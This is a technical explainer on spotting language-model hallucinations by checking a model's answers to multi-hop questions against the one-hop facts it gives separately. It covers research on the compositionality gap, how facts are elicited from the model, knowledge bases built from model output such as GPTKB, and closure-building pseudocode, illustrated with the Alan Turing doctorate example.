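# Detecting Hallucinations by Checking a Model's Composed Claims Against Its Own Atomic Facts

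## What the check compares, and why a model can contradict its own facts

A large language model is a program that learns from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. It picks up a great many facts on the way, and people put questions to it much as they would consult an encyclopedia. Some of its answers are false. Researchers call such an answer a hallucination: a false statement in the form of a plain fact, which reads exactly like a true one. (The word has a second use, for a summary that departs from the document it summarises. Only the first use matters here.)

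One way to look for hallucinations without an outside source is to ask a model a few simple questions, work out what its answers jointly imply, and compare the result with its answer to a single question that combines them. Suppose a model correctly answers that Alan Turing, the British mathematician, took his doctorate at Princeton University, and that Princeton University is in the United States. Asked for the country of the university where Turing took his doctorate, the same model answers "the United Kingdom". The three answers can't all be true, and one can see this without knowing anything about Turing.

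### Terms

An atomic fact, or one-hop fact, is a statement by the model that links one subject to one value by one relation, whether or not it is true. "Turing took his doctorate at Princeton University" is an atomic fact, and so is "Turing took his doctorate at Cambridge" if the model gives that answer. A composed claim, or multi-hop claim, depends for its truth on two or more atomic facts joined through a shared entity, such as Princeton. The shared entity is usually called the bridge, as in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026).

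The check compares two answers to a composed question, one direct and one derived. If f(x) is the university where x took a doctorate and g(y) is the country of university y, then the correct answer to the composed question about Turing is g(f(Turing)). The direct answer is what the model gives when asked for this country in a single question. The derived answer is what follows from the model's atomic facts, whether a program combines them or someone asks the model for f(Turing) and then for the country of the university it names.

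The fact set contains all the atomic facts that a checker has collected from the model, and the closure is the fact set plus everything that follows from it under stated rules. Many of those rules concern functional relations, such as place of birth, which allow only one value per subject. Without such a rule, two different values often don't contradict each other, since a person can have two employers, for example. A flag is the verdict that a composed claim contradicts the closure and that someone should reject or review the claim.

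Precision, recall and false-alarm rate measure how well a detector works. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model answers 100 composed questions directly and gets 30 wrong, a base error rate of 30%. The check flags 25 answers, of which 20 are false and 5 are true. Its precision, the share of flagged claims that are false, is 20/25, or 80%. Its recall, the share of false claims that it flags, is 20/30, or about 67%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of true claims that it flags, is 5/70, or about 7%.

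Some detectors give each answer a score instead of a yes or no. The usual measure for these is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen false answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen true one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. A yes-or-no detector also has an AUROC, equal to (1 + recall − false-alarm rate)/2, or about 0.80 in the made-up case.

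### Three versions of the Turing example

The same check can succeed, miss an error or raise a false alarm, depending on what the model gives as its atomic facts.

| Atomic facts from the model | Derived answer | Direct answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate at Princeton; Princeton is in the United States | United States | United Kingdom (false) | The check flags a false claim |
| Doctorate at Cambridge (false); Cambridge is in the United Kingdom | United Kingdom | United Kingdom (false) | The check misses a false claim |
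| Doctorate at Cambridge (false); Cambridge is in the United Kingdom | United Kingdom | United States (true) | The check flags a true claim |

Cambridge is an easy mistake to make, since Turing studied there before he went to Princeton. Once the mistake is in the fact set, the check compares claims against a false fact. It accepts "the United Kingdom" because that answer agrees with Cambridge, and it would reject "the United States", the model's only correct statement on the subject.

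In the version with the true facts, there are four statements: Turing took his doctorate at Princeton; Princeton is in the United States; a university is in only one country; and the university where Turing took his doctorate is in the United Kingdom. At least one must be false, but the contradiction does not show which. Agreement does not prove that statements are true, because false statements can also agree with one another.

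### How this differs from other detectors

Resampling means asking a model the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and treating disagreement among the answers as a warning. This works when the model is guessing. If the model answers "the United Kingdom" ten times out of ten, resampling doesn't detect a problem, but a second route to the answer, by way of Princeton, still can. *Operads for compositional reasoning in LLMs* (Bottman and Richardson, 2026) extends the idea of a second route by splitting a question into a tree of sub-questions and comparing the answers from every way of merging neighbouring sub-questions. For example, "Who was First Lady when World War 2 ended?" is a chain of three lookups (the date, the president, the president's wife), which gives four versions to compare, from all three asked separately to all three asked at once. The paper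 reports tests from a companion paper, with twelve models and four sets of multi-hop questions, in which agreement among the versions correlated strongly with accuracy and did better than resampling.

Another approach is to ask the model whether it is sure. But the same strong association between Turing and Britain that produced the false answer may well produce a confident "yes". The check instead compares the claim with other claims from the model and looks for a conflict.

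Comparing a text with a source, such as an encyclopedia article or a search result, is different because the source may contain information the model lacks. A source would expose the Cambridge error, but somebody has to find one that covers the claim and is itself right. A check against the model's own facts needs only the model, so it cannot detect an error that appears in all of the model's answers.

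### The compositionality gap

To flag the composed claim, when it conflicts with the atomic facts, is to bet on the facts. The bet makes sense only if models are better at looking up single facts than at joining them. In 2022 Press and colleagues showed that they were. As Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) recount in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, they put two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic matters to the GPT-3 family of models, and checked whether a model that solved the separate hops also solved the composition. The compositionality gap is the share of composed questions that a model gets wrong among those whose sub-questions it gets right:

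gap = P(direct answer wrong | both atomic facts right)

The gap was originally about 40% for GPT-3, according to *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), and greater size alone did not close it. GPT-3 and that figure are now out of date, but the measure is still in use.

The gap also measures the share of direct answers that the check can catch as errors when the model gets both atomic facts right. The derived answer is then right too, so if the question has only one right answer, a wrong direct answer must contradict it. A gap of 40% therefore means that 40% of the direct answers to these questions are errors that the check will catch.

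Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023), in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, tested hypothetical consistency, which is a model's ability to predict its own output. They gave models the start of a passage and asked them to pick their own continuation from five options. Three of the four GPT-3 models in the main test did no better than chance. The largest, davinci-003, picked correctly 26–31% of the time on Wikipedia passages, compared with 20% for guessing. GPT-4 did much better on everyday dialogue, reaching 60% at best. When collecting atomic facts, it is therefore better to ask the model the question itself than to ask what it *would* answer.

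The other failure Chen and colleagues describe, compositional inconsistency, matters most for the check. For example, a model that answers 6 to the inner question 2 × 3 should give the same final answer to (2 × 3) + (6/2) as to 6 + (6/2). They call a model compositionally consistent when its inner answer is correct and the two final answers match. They call it inconsistent when only one of these conditions holds. They leave out cases where neither holds, on the ground that nothing follows from them either way.

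Chen and colleagues' definition and the check can give different results on the Turing example. Both flag a model that answers Princeton and then "the United Kingdom". A model that answers Cambridge and then "the United Kingdom" is inconsistent by their definition, even though its two answers agree, and a model that answers Cambridge and then "the United States" is left out of their count. The results differ because Chen and colleagues have an answer key for the inner question, while a detector in use has none and can only test whether the two answers agree.

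Still, the results give some evidence about where contradictions come from. The two best models, davinci-003 and GPT-4, were consistent less than half the time on nested arithmetic, and less than 65% of the time when they translated questions about US geography into a database language. In 90% of the arithmetic inconsistencies, the inner answer was correct, so it was right to trust the parts over the whole. On the geography questions the share was only about 59%, so trusting the parts is unlikely to work equally well on every task.

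### Hopping too late

A model can give "Princeton" and "the United States" when asked for each separately, yet fail to get from one to the other. One explanation is the order in which the network does its work. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, sends a prompt through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers, called the hidden state, at every word position, and each pass through the stack (a forward pass) produces one piece of the answer. A model that doesn't write out its reasoning has to complete both lookups, one after the other, within the stack before it starts its answer.

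In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) followed this process in six open models, using prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" from a set of 82,020. They used a method that turns a hidden state into readable text, and often found the bridge, John Lennon, in the early layers at the word "Imagine". The answer, Yoko Ono, appeared only in later layers, at the last word of the prompt. On prompts that the 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B completed correctly, the bridge first appeared at layer 8 on average and the answer at layer 17.

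On this account, a model's layers do not all hold the same knowledge. If the fact about Lennon's spouse is stored in layers before the one where "Lennon" emerges, the second lookup fails, even though the model can recall that fact when the prompt names Lennon. Similarly, "Princeton" may emerge after the layers that could have supplied "the United States".

To test this, Biran and colleagues took prompts where a model had both single facts right but the composed answer wrong. They copied a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one and resumed the computation from there, so the network could attempt the lookup again. This repaired between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the word position. That is good evidence that the model had the knowledge, but the figure is something like an upper bound, because a repair counts if any pair of layers works, and nobody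 knows in advance which pair to choose. The timing evidence is weaker than the theory's name suggests. In four of the six models, the bridge appeared later on average in the failed cases (layer 12 against layer 9 in LLaMA 3 8B), but in the other two it appeared slightly earlier.

So lateness is probably only part of the problem. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) cites evidence that larger models show stronger signs of the first lookup but barely improve on the second, which also points to the second hop as the weak point. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer a reason. They trained a small eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts. It saw every fact on its own and some facts in two-hop combinations as well. After long training, it handled new combinations perfectly if both facts had appeared in combinations during training,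 and it improved partially if only the second fact had. If it had seen the second fact only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance however long the training went on.

Zhang and colleagues think that when a model recalls a single fact, the lower layers find the answer by the middle of the stack, so the upper layers learn only to pass it to the output. In a two-hop question, the middle of the stack holds the bridge instead, and the upper layers have never learned to look anything up from there. When they ran the same layers a second time, the model could compose facts it had previously failed to compose.

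This is a toy experiment, and its findings may not carry over to real language models. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* points out that controlled studies have tended to train on the answer alone, whereas real language models learn from every word. Still, experiments closer to practice point the same way. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, after training on invented facts, could not compose two of them but could sometimes compose an invented fact with a natural one. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), a study with made-up biographies, training on composed questions helped with new questions about the same people but never with questions about people left out of that training. If the pattern holds for full-size models, contradictions should be most common on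 subjects that training texts seldom discuss in combination. Unfortunately, these are likely to be obscure subjects, where the single facts are also less reliable.

The hops do not always appear in order inside the network. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found no exceptions in two-hop questions, but in longer chains the final answer could often be read from an earlier layer than the first bridge. They attribute failures to weak recall of the later facts in the early layers and weak selection among candidates in the deep layers. Longer chains also fail more often. The counts they give for Llama 3 8B imply a gap of 41% for two hops and 59% for both three and four.

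### Shortcuts by association

A model may also skip the bridge. "Turing" and "the United Kingdom" often appear together in text, so when a question mentions Turing and asks for a country, the model may answer "the United Kingdom" without looking up any university.

Li and colleagues found a nearly identical case, in which the question asked for the home country of the sport played by Giorgio Chinaglia, an Italian footballer. The expected answer is England, but LLaMA-2-7B answered "Italy". When they read out the hidden states, the pattern matched the one for the plain question about Chinaglia's own home country. Shortcuts of this sort made up 12% of 200 two-hop examples. The most common error, at 36%, was to give the bridge entity as the final answer. For example, when asked for the head of state of the country where the artist ORLAN holds citizenship, the model replied "France". Such an error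 is easy to catch because the question asks for a person and the answer is a country. The shortcut is more dangerous because its answer is of the right type and looks plausible.

Biran and colleagues used a simple test to keep shortcuts out of their data. They removed part of the prompt, leaving "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is", and dropped the case if the model still answered "Yoko Ono". The same test would work for the Turing example. If a model completes "The country of Alan Turing is" with "the United Kingdom", it may have taken a shortcut when it gives the same answer to the question about his doctorate.

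A model can skip the intermediate step and still answer correctly. Khandelwal and Pavlick studied compositions that Llama 3 3B got right. For some tasks, the intermediate result showed up clearly inside the network. For others, such as finding the birth year of a film's director, the model produced the year with no detectable trace of the director. Which method the model used was only weakly related to accuracy. Liu and colleagues note that a model can also get the composed question right and one of the single questions wrong, so a true claim about Turing's doctorate can contradict a false atomic fact about Cambridge. The direct and derived answers draw on partly separate memories, which is why comparing them is informative and why the derived answer should not always be preferred.

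### The gap in newer models

Since GPT-3, models have become much larger, and many now write out their reasoning before they answer. Size has helped less than one might expect. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the gap on four tasks with 100 examples each, two factual, one arithmetic, and one combining antonyms and translation. The gap shrank as models grew, but by less each time, and the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, did no better than the one with 70 billion. Their wider set of tasks includes one very close to the Turing question, in which the model must name the year a given person's university was founded. Llama 3 3B got both hops and the composition right on fewer than ten of the 4,992 examples.

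*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models on 967 four-hop questions, each with four options and a calculation step. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 49% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 55%. With it, they reached 71% and 73%. Even on questions where the models answered every step correctly, their accuracy without written reasoning averaged only about 60%, and written reasoning added about 22 points.

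| Models | Gap without written reasoning | Gap with written reasoning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B to 405B | 72% falling to 39% | | Khandelwal and Pavlick |
| OLMo 2, 1B to 32B | 74% falling to 49% | | Khandelwal and Pavlick |
| DeepSeek-V3; DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% | Khandelwal and Pavlick |
| GPT-4o; o4-mini | 49% | 18% | Khandelwal and Pavlick |
| Average over several models, four hops | about 40% | about 18% | Gu and colleagues |

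The rows are not strictly comparable. Four-hop questions with arithmetic are harder than the Turing question, and a model can guess some multiple-choice answers correctly. GPT-4o and o4-mini are also different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole drop between them. Still, the difference goes in the same direction in each pair. A model that writes "Turing took his doctorate at Princeton" before it names the country has put the bridge, Princeton, into its own prompt, so it has only one fact left to look up.

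Writing out the steps is not always enough. *AgentCoMa* (2025), a set of tasks that each combine one commonsense step with one arithmetic step, found an average gap of 29%, which was as large for reasoning models as for other models. A model that answers immediately can also fail when the facts are in its prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested 8-billion-parameter models that had only been pretrained, on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave the birth years of three people, followed by three statements that another person was born in the same year as one of them. When asked for the birth year of one of these other people, the best models were right about half the time, compared with a third for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text to the prompt removed most of that advantage.

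Models newer than GPT-5.4 may have a smaller gap between direct and derived answers, so anyone relying on the check should measure the gap again for their own model. The more a model reasons in writing, the more its "direct" answer is itself derived, which leaves fewer contradictions to find. This does not apply to quick answers given without reasoning, or to composed claims that a model makes in passing in a longer text, without being asked a question or writing out the steps.

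## Asking the model for its one-hop facts

To test the answer "the United Kingdom", a checker needs the model's atomic facts, which it can get only by asking the model more questions. The wording matters because the model may respond to a question that hints at the composed claim with a fact that agrees with that claim, and to a vague question with a fact about something else.

### One claim or a large set

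A checker can collect facts for one claim at a time, or build a large fact set in advance and check any number of claims against it. For the Turing claim, the first method takes only two or three extra questions. With a large set, each later check takes little compute, but most of the facts will never be used, the fact needed for a particular claim may be missing, and every new version of the model needs a new set.

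A middle course is to collect all the model's facts on one topic. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, did this for ancient Babylon, a television series and the German share index. GPT-4.1-mini gave about 11,700 facts on Babylon in three hours, and their runs on OpenAI models cost about $80 in total. But three of the five open models they tried were still producing new entities after 96 hours, many of them invented, and Llama 4 Scout had reached 2.5 million facts about Babylon.

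### Splitting the claim

The claim about Turing's doctorate splits into two questions, "Where did Turing get his doctorate?" and "In which country is that university?" In the second question, the checker replaces "that university" with the model's answer to the first, even if that answer is wrong. Writing in "Princeton" because it is correct would bring in an outside source.

Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, used a strong model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to split 1,433 questions into steps, then checked every split by hand. Each split is a small program. "Which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital city?" becomes requests for the founding members, the capital of each, and the northernmost of those capitals. Placeholders carry answers from one step to the next, and each step specifies its answer type, such as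 a list or a number.

The hand-checking matters because a bad split can produce a contradiction even when the model has made no mistake. Suppose the splitter writes "Where did Turing study?" The model may correctly answer "Cambridge", which makes the derived answer "the United Kingdom". If the direct answer was "the United States", the check flags a true claim.

Nobody can read every split when a detector runs all day, so a model has to write them. A stronger model will probably write better ones, but it should supply only the questions, since the facts must come from the model under test. The model under test can also write its own splits. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had Llama 65B write questions about its own draft answers and then revise the drafts. When asked to list members of Wikipedia categories,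 19% of the entries in its final lists were right when it wrote its own yes-or-no questions, compared with 16% when the questions came from a fixed template.

If the model has written out its reasoning, an extractor can take the facts from that text instead. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) includes a prompt for extracting complete sentences that make sense without any context, such as "The capital of Iceland is Reykjavik", and excluding keywords, interpretations of the question and steps of a plan. This takes little compute, but the extracted facts come from the same train of thought as the answer, so their agreement with it shows little more than that the answer follows from the reasoning.

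### A fresh conversation for each question

A language model's reply depends on everything already in the conversation. If the conversation contains "the United Kingdom" when the checker asks where Turing took his doctorate, the model is more likely to reply "Cambridge", which would hide the contradiction. The checker should therefore ask each one-hop question in a new conversation that contains neither the composed question nor its answer.

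Dhuliawala and colleagues measured the effect by changing what was in Llama 65B's context while it answered its own verification questions. One task was to list people of a given profession born in a given city.

| What the model could see | Share of names in the final list that were right |
|---|---|
| No verification (the plain list) | 17% |
| Draft and all questions together | 29% |
| All questions, without the draft | 36% |
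| One question at a time, without the draft | 32% |

Hiding the draft helped here and in the other tests. Separating the questions made no consistent difference once the draft was hidden. Llama 65B is an old model, but *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports a related effect in later models. A model that can see its first answer becomes more confident in it and tends to stick to it, even without new information. Models also gave too much weight to advice against their answer, so a prompt that hints at a mistake also biases the answer.

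The same experiments give a good reason to ask for single facts. Only about 17% of the names in Llama's plain lists were right, but the model correctly answered about 70% of the questions about individual names. ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, but then answered Chicago when asked where she was born.

Madhwal and colleagues compared asking each sub-question in a separate call with asking all of them in a single call. For both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, separate calls gave less accurate final answers on all six sets of questions, by up to 8 percentage points. A likely reason is that a question on its own loses context that would have made its meaning clear. The checker therefore has to restore that context without revealing the claim.

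### Wording the questions

Open questions, such as "Where did Turing take his doctorate?", are safer than yes-or-no questions, such as "Did Turing take his doctorate at Cambridge?" In the test with Wikipedia categories, open questions raised the share of correct entries from 19% to 22%. Dhuliawala and colleagues also noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever answer was implied in a yes-or-no question.

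The prompt should also allow "I don't know" as an answer, because a model that has to name a university will name one even when it lacks the fact. The checker should record "I don't know" as a missing fact, not as evidence that Turing had no doctorate.

When a relation can have several values, as with Turing's employers, the checker should prompt the model for all of them and store each one separately. Even then, a value's absence from the list is weak evidence that the model would output "no" if prompted about that value directly.

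Facts that change over time can create false conflicts. Albert Schweitzer earned a doctorate in 1899 at the University of Strasbourg, which was then in Germany and is now in France. "Germany" and "France" can both be right, depending on the year, so the question should state the year.

Names need a description that distinguishes between people or institutions with the same name, but the description must not contain the answer. "Alan Turing, the British mathematician" would strengthen the association that may have produced the false claim, and "Princeton University in New Jersey" nearly states the country. A year of birth or founding works better.

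In a large set of facts, a program has to work out which names refer to the same thing. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) first merges spelling variants such as "U.S." and "US" and drops general words such as "engineer". When two remaining names are close in meaning, a model compares the opening words of the articles about them. This merges "Deutschland" with "Germany" and keeps Apple the company separate from the fruit. The method still merges two different places if both are called just "Dresden".

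Asking about a fact in both directions provides a second check on it. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) describes models that answer "before" more often than "after", and that sometimes work out B's relation to A when asked for A's relation to B, then fail to reverse it. For Turing's doctorate, the reverse question is who took a doctorate at Princeton in the 1930s. Finding Turing on the list supports the forward answer, but his absence may only mean that the list is incomplete.

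Finally, each fact needs a measure of the model's confidence in it. One option is to ask the model for a number between 0 and 1. Saeed and Razniewski tried this for the entities that a model linked to in its articles, and dropped those below 0.75. When the model first wrote a fact sheet, this filter raised the share of true claims in the articles only from 93.0% to 93.7%, and they left it out of their large run.

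The other option is to ask several times and count how often each fact appears. Giordano and Razniewski collected facts on each topic ten times and kept those that appeared in at least three runs. The results varied even with the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. Two runs on Babylon shared only about a third of their combined entity names, counting exact matches, and the number of facts about King Hammurabi ranged from 14 to 40. Much of the variation was in the wording, so a checker has to merge paraphrases before counting. Popular entities were more repeatable than obscure ones. Counting identifies the facts that rarely recur, but how to treat them is a separate problem.

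### The prompts and records for Turing

Each question goes into its own conversation, ten times, after the same instruction: "Answer from memory. Give every correct value, with the year where there is one. If you don't know, write 'unknown'. Add a confidence from 0 to 1." The questions are:

1. "Which university or universities awarded a PhD to Alan Turing, the mathematician born in 1912?"
2. "In which country was [university from question 1] in [year from question 1]?"
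3. "Which mathematicians received a PhD from [university from question 1] between 1930 and 1940?"

With made-up counts and confidences, the records might look like this:

| Subject | Relation | Value | Year | Question | Repeat count | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing (born 1912) | took doctorate at | Princeton University | 1938 | 1 | 9 of 10 | 0.95 |
| Alan Turing (born 1912) | took doctorate at | University of Cambridge | 1938 | 1 | 1 of 10 | 0.80 |
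| Princeton University (founded 1746) | is in country | United States | 1938 | 2 | 10 of 10 | 0.99 |
| Princeton University (founded 1746) | awarded doctorate to | Alan Turing (born 1912) | 1930–1940 | 3 | 7 of 10 | 0.90 |

The stray answer "Cambridge" stays in the table because it shows that the model's answers are inconsistent. The direct answer, "the United Kingdom", goes into a separate record with its own count. If it entered the fact set, the check would compare the claim with itself.

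### Checking a text fact by fact

Some detectors break a text into single facts and question the model about each one, but don't work out what the facts jointly imply. Their results show how well questioning alone detects hallucinations.

*Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) introduces ConFactCheck, which marks the names, numbers and dates in a sentence and writes a question about each. For "Argentina won the World Cup in the years 1978, 1986 and 2006", one question is about the years. The model answers at low temperature, and a second model judges whether the new answer (1978, 1986 and 2022) matches the old one. If the answers match, ConFactCheck also checks the probabilities of the five most likely words at each point in the answer. If these are nearly equal, the model was close to guessing, so ConFactCheck still marks the fact as false.

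Gupta and colleagues tested ConFactCheck on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with four datasets. The main baseline was SelfCheckGPT, a resampling method that compares a text with 20 others from the same prompt. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, where a perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores the base error rate. ConFactCheck scored higher than the best version of SelfCheckGPT in three of the eight comparisons, lower in four and the same in one. On HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions, ConFactCheck scored 0.83 and SelfCheckGPT 0.86 with Llama, while with Qwen they scored 0.84 and 0.82. ConFactCheck was therefore about as good, and it needed an average of 3.8 calls to the model instead of 20. Questions about randomly chosen words worked nearly as well as questions about names and dates, which suggests that the choice of words matters less than asking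 questions at all.

In one case, ConFactCheck failed because its question, "Who was the building named after?", left out the context needed to identify the building. In another, a model correctly named the Eisenhower Executive Office Building but added that it dated from 1952, when construction actually ran from 1871 to 1888. ConFactCheck correctly flagged the date, but this counted as a false alarm because the answer key covered only the name.

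Kale and Alfeo (2025), in *Lie to Me*, tested whether splitting sentences into facts improves hallucination detection. They ran three existing detectors on whole sentences and then on a graph of facts. To build the graph, the model turns a sentence into atomic facts, written as triples such as (Alan Turing, took doctorate at, Princeton University). In self-questioning, the model writes a question about each triple, answers it and scores the agreement. In self-confidence, it scores each triple directly. SelfCheckGPT with a graph looks for the closest triple in each of 20 resampled texts. The sentence's score is the average over its triples.

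The models were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One dataset came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and had equal numbers of right and wrong answers by the models. The other, WikiBio GPT-4o, has 501 sentences from encyclopedia-style texts, 241 of them false. The figures are the share of sentences each detector classified correctly, without and with the graph.

| Detector and dataset | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
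|---|---|---|
| Self-questioning, SimpleQA | 60% → 67% | 62% → 63% |
| Self-confidence, SimpleQA | 57% → 64% | 53% → 56% |
| Self-questioning, WikiBio GPT-4o | 72% → 79% | 62% → 69% |
| Self-confidence, WikiBio GPT-4o | 79% → 85% | 78% → 84% |
| SelfCheckGPT, WikiBio GPT-4o | 63% → 72% | 60% → 70% |

Adding the graph helped every time. Self-confidence with a graph beat plain SelfCheckGPT by 22 points on GPT-4o and 24 on Gemini, and it needed no resampling. That margin overstates the method's advantage, however, because Kale and Alfeo used a version of SelfCheckGPT that only measures how similar the texts are. The version that did best in Gupta and colleagues' tests uses a model to compare them. Kale and Alfeo also chose the cut-off between true and false that gave each detector its best result.

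The gap between the datasets is more informative. People wrote the false sentences in WikiBio GPT-4o or made them by altering true ones, so GPT-4o was judging errors it had not made. On SimpleQA the models judged their own wrong answers, and the best result was only 67%, where chance is 50%. Splitting a text into facts makes errors easier to see, but a model that consistently makes an error will often confirm it when checking each fact separately. Averaging can also hide an error. If one of five triples scores 0 and the others score 1, the sentence still scores 0.8.

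### Collecting facts in bulk: GPTKB

The largest attempt to collect a model's facts in advance is GPTKB, which Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) built from GPT-4o-mini in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*. They started with one entity, the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and prompted the model for all the facts it could give about him, as subject-predicate-object triples. They then had the model identify the named entities among the objects, such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and made each one the subject of a new prompt, which led to Alan Turing in two steps.

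After ten rounds, Hu and colleagues had asked about 5.8 million entities and received facts about 2.9 million. The prompt included the instruction "If you don't know the subject, return an empty list" and the same instruction for anything that was not a named entity. The process produced 101 million triples in 27 hours for about $3,500, including trial runs.

The prompt suggested 50 to 100 facts for very popular subjects and "5 or 10" for less popular ones, and the number of triples per entity clusters at these values, with 860,000 entities having ten. A model that can recall only six facts will probably make up four more if the prompt suggests ten, so anyone building a checker should be careful about suggesting a number in the prompt.

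To audit the set, Hu and colleagues searched the web for 1,000 of its triples and had another model, Llama 3.1 70B, compare each one with the top five results. It rated 31% true, 61% plausible, 1% implausible and 7% false. The search results therefore neither confirmed nor refuted most of the facts. The share of triples confirmed by the web also varied by model. In a comparison on about 20,000 entities per model, it was 38% for GPT-4o-mini, 69% for Llama 3.1 70B and 78% for GPT-4o.

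*GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer version that uses GPT-4.1. It holds 100 million triples about 6.1 million entities, and took 18 days and $14,136 to build. The automatic audit rated 75.5% of the triples true, 5% plausible and 19.5% false. A manual check of 100 triples found 75% true and 14% false. GPT-4.1 is unlikely to be less truthful than GPT-4o-mini, so the share rated false probably rose from 7% because the judge chose "plausible" less often.

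*Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) examined the errors in 50 triples from this version that it could not confirm. In 32 of them, the subject was real but the object was wrong, though often closely related to the right one. For example, the model assigned William McKinley to the wrong Ohio congressional district, the same kind of error as placing Turing's doctorate at Cambridge. Another nine had subjects that were non-existent, ambiguous or very obscure, and the last nine had relations that made no sense. Accuracy stayed level as the collection moved away from the seed, whereas it had fallen in the older version.

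*LLMpedia*, a successor from the same group in Dresden, has the model write encyclopedia articles instead of triples. It used GPT-5-mini to generate about a million articles. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, a judge found that Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted only 1.2%, and could not settle the rest. The articles are closer to what people read, but a checker would have to split them into atomic facts before using them.

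Both versions of GPTKB also contain many facts stated in only one direction. In the older version, only 8,000 of 318,000 statements about spouses have a matching statement in the reverse direction. In the newer one, the share is 16% for spouses and 23% for siblings. Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for 100 of the missing spouses. It gave the expected name in 9 cases, no name in 13, and a wrong name in the other 78. Some of the original statements were probably false, but the result still suggests that most of the gaps were not just oversights in collecting the facts. Asking the reverse question may therefore add errors to a fact set as well as expose them.

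Other faults come from joining millions of separate answers into one set. At least 2% of the entities in the newer version are duplicates under another name, so facts about "Alan Turing" and "Alan Mathison Turing" might never be connected. Eliza Hamilton is the title character's wife in the musical *Hamilton* in one fact and the historical person in the next. The model also used 936,000 different names for relations, which a program reduced to 381,000 by merging those with similar meanings. The program merged "founder" with "founder of", so a company could appear to have founded the person who started it.

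## Deriving the closure and testing a claim against it

Leaving aside the stray answer "Cambridge", no single fact the model gave about Turing conflicts with the claim that he earned his doctorate in the United Kingdom. One fact gives a university, and another gives that university's country. These two facts conflict with the claim only when combined, and a short program can combine any number of facts.

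The program first builds the closure and then tests the claim against it:

```
# Build the closure
for each atomic fact f:
    closure[f] = {f}                      # f rests on itself
repeat:
    for each rule, and each group of statements that fits its "if" part:
        c = the rule's conclusion
        if c is not in closure:
            closure[c] = all atomic facts behind the group
until a full pass adds nothing new

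# Test the claim
pro = the claim is in closure
con = some statement s in closure excludes the claim
if pro and con:   stop: the fact set contradicts itself
if pro:           return SUPPORTED, closure[claim]
if con:           return CONTRADICTED, closure[s]
otherwise:        return UNDECIDED
```

For Turing, the program loads "Turing took his doctorate at Princeton" and "Princeton is in the United States". It applies the rule that if x took a doctorate at y, and y is in country z, then x took a doctorate in z. The first pass adds "Turing took his doctorate in the United States", derived from both facts. The second pass adds nothing, so the loop stops. The country in the claim is different, so the program returns CONTRADICTED together with the two facts.

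The loop always ends, because these rules only connect names that are already in the fact set. But the closure can be much larger than the fact set. For example, if 19 facts list 20 people in order of birth, each born before the next, the closure has 190 statements.

From the list of supporting facts, a reviewer can see where to look and how firm a flag is, since the records include a repeat count for each fact. If someone later retracts a fact, the program can withdraw the conclusions that depended on it, but only if it has stored every derivation of each conclusion or recomputes the closure. Conclusions often have more than one derivation. Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, labeled the temporal relation between every two events in 360 short narratives. On average, 89% of the relations in a narrative also followed from two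 others.

Some conflicts appear only when the rules are applied to the claim itself. Suppose the fact set gives the country of Turing's doctorate but no university, and the claim is that he took it at ETH Zurich. Nothing in the closure directly contradicts this. But if the program adds the claim to a copy of the closure and runs the rules again, it derives "Switzerland" as the country, which conflicts with the country in the fact set.

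In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so two conflicting facts would make the whole closure useless. But the loop draws only the conclusions that its rules specify. A conflict about Turing's doctorate therefore doesn't affect facts about the length of a river, and the program can keep running while someone decides which fact to drop.

### Rules for chains, orders and kinship

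The Turing rule chains two relations. If one relation leads from x to y and another leads from y to z, the rule gives the relation between x and z. Nested places work the same way, from city to state to country. A chain can also produce several correct answers. "Turing studied at Cambridge" and "Turing studied at Princeton" lead to "Turing studied in the United Kingdom" and "Turing studied in the United States".

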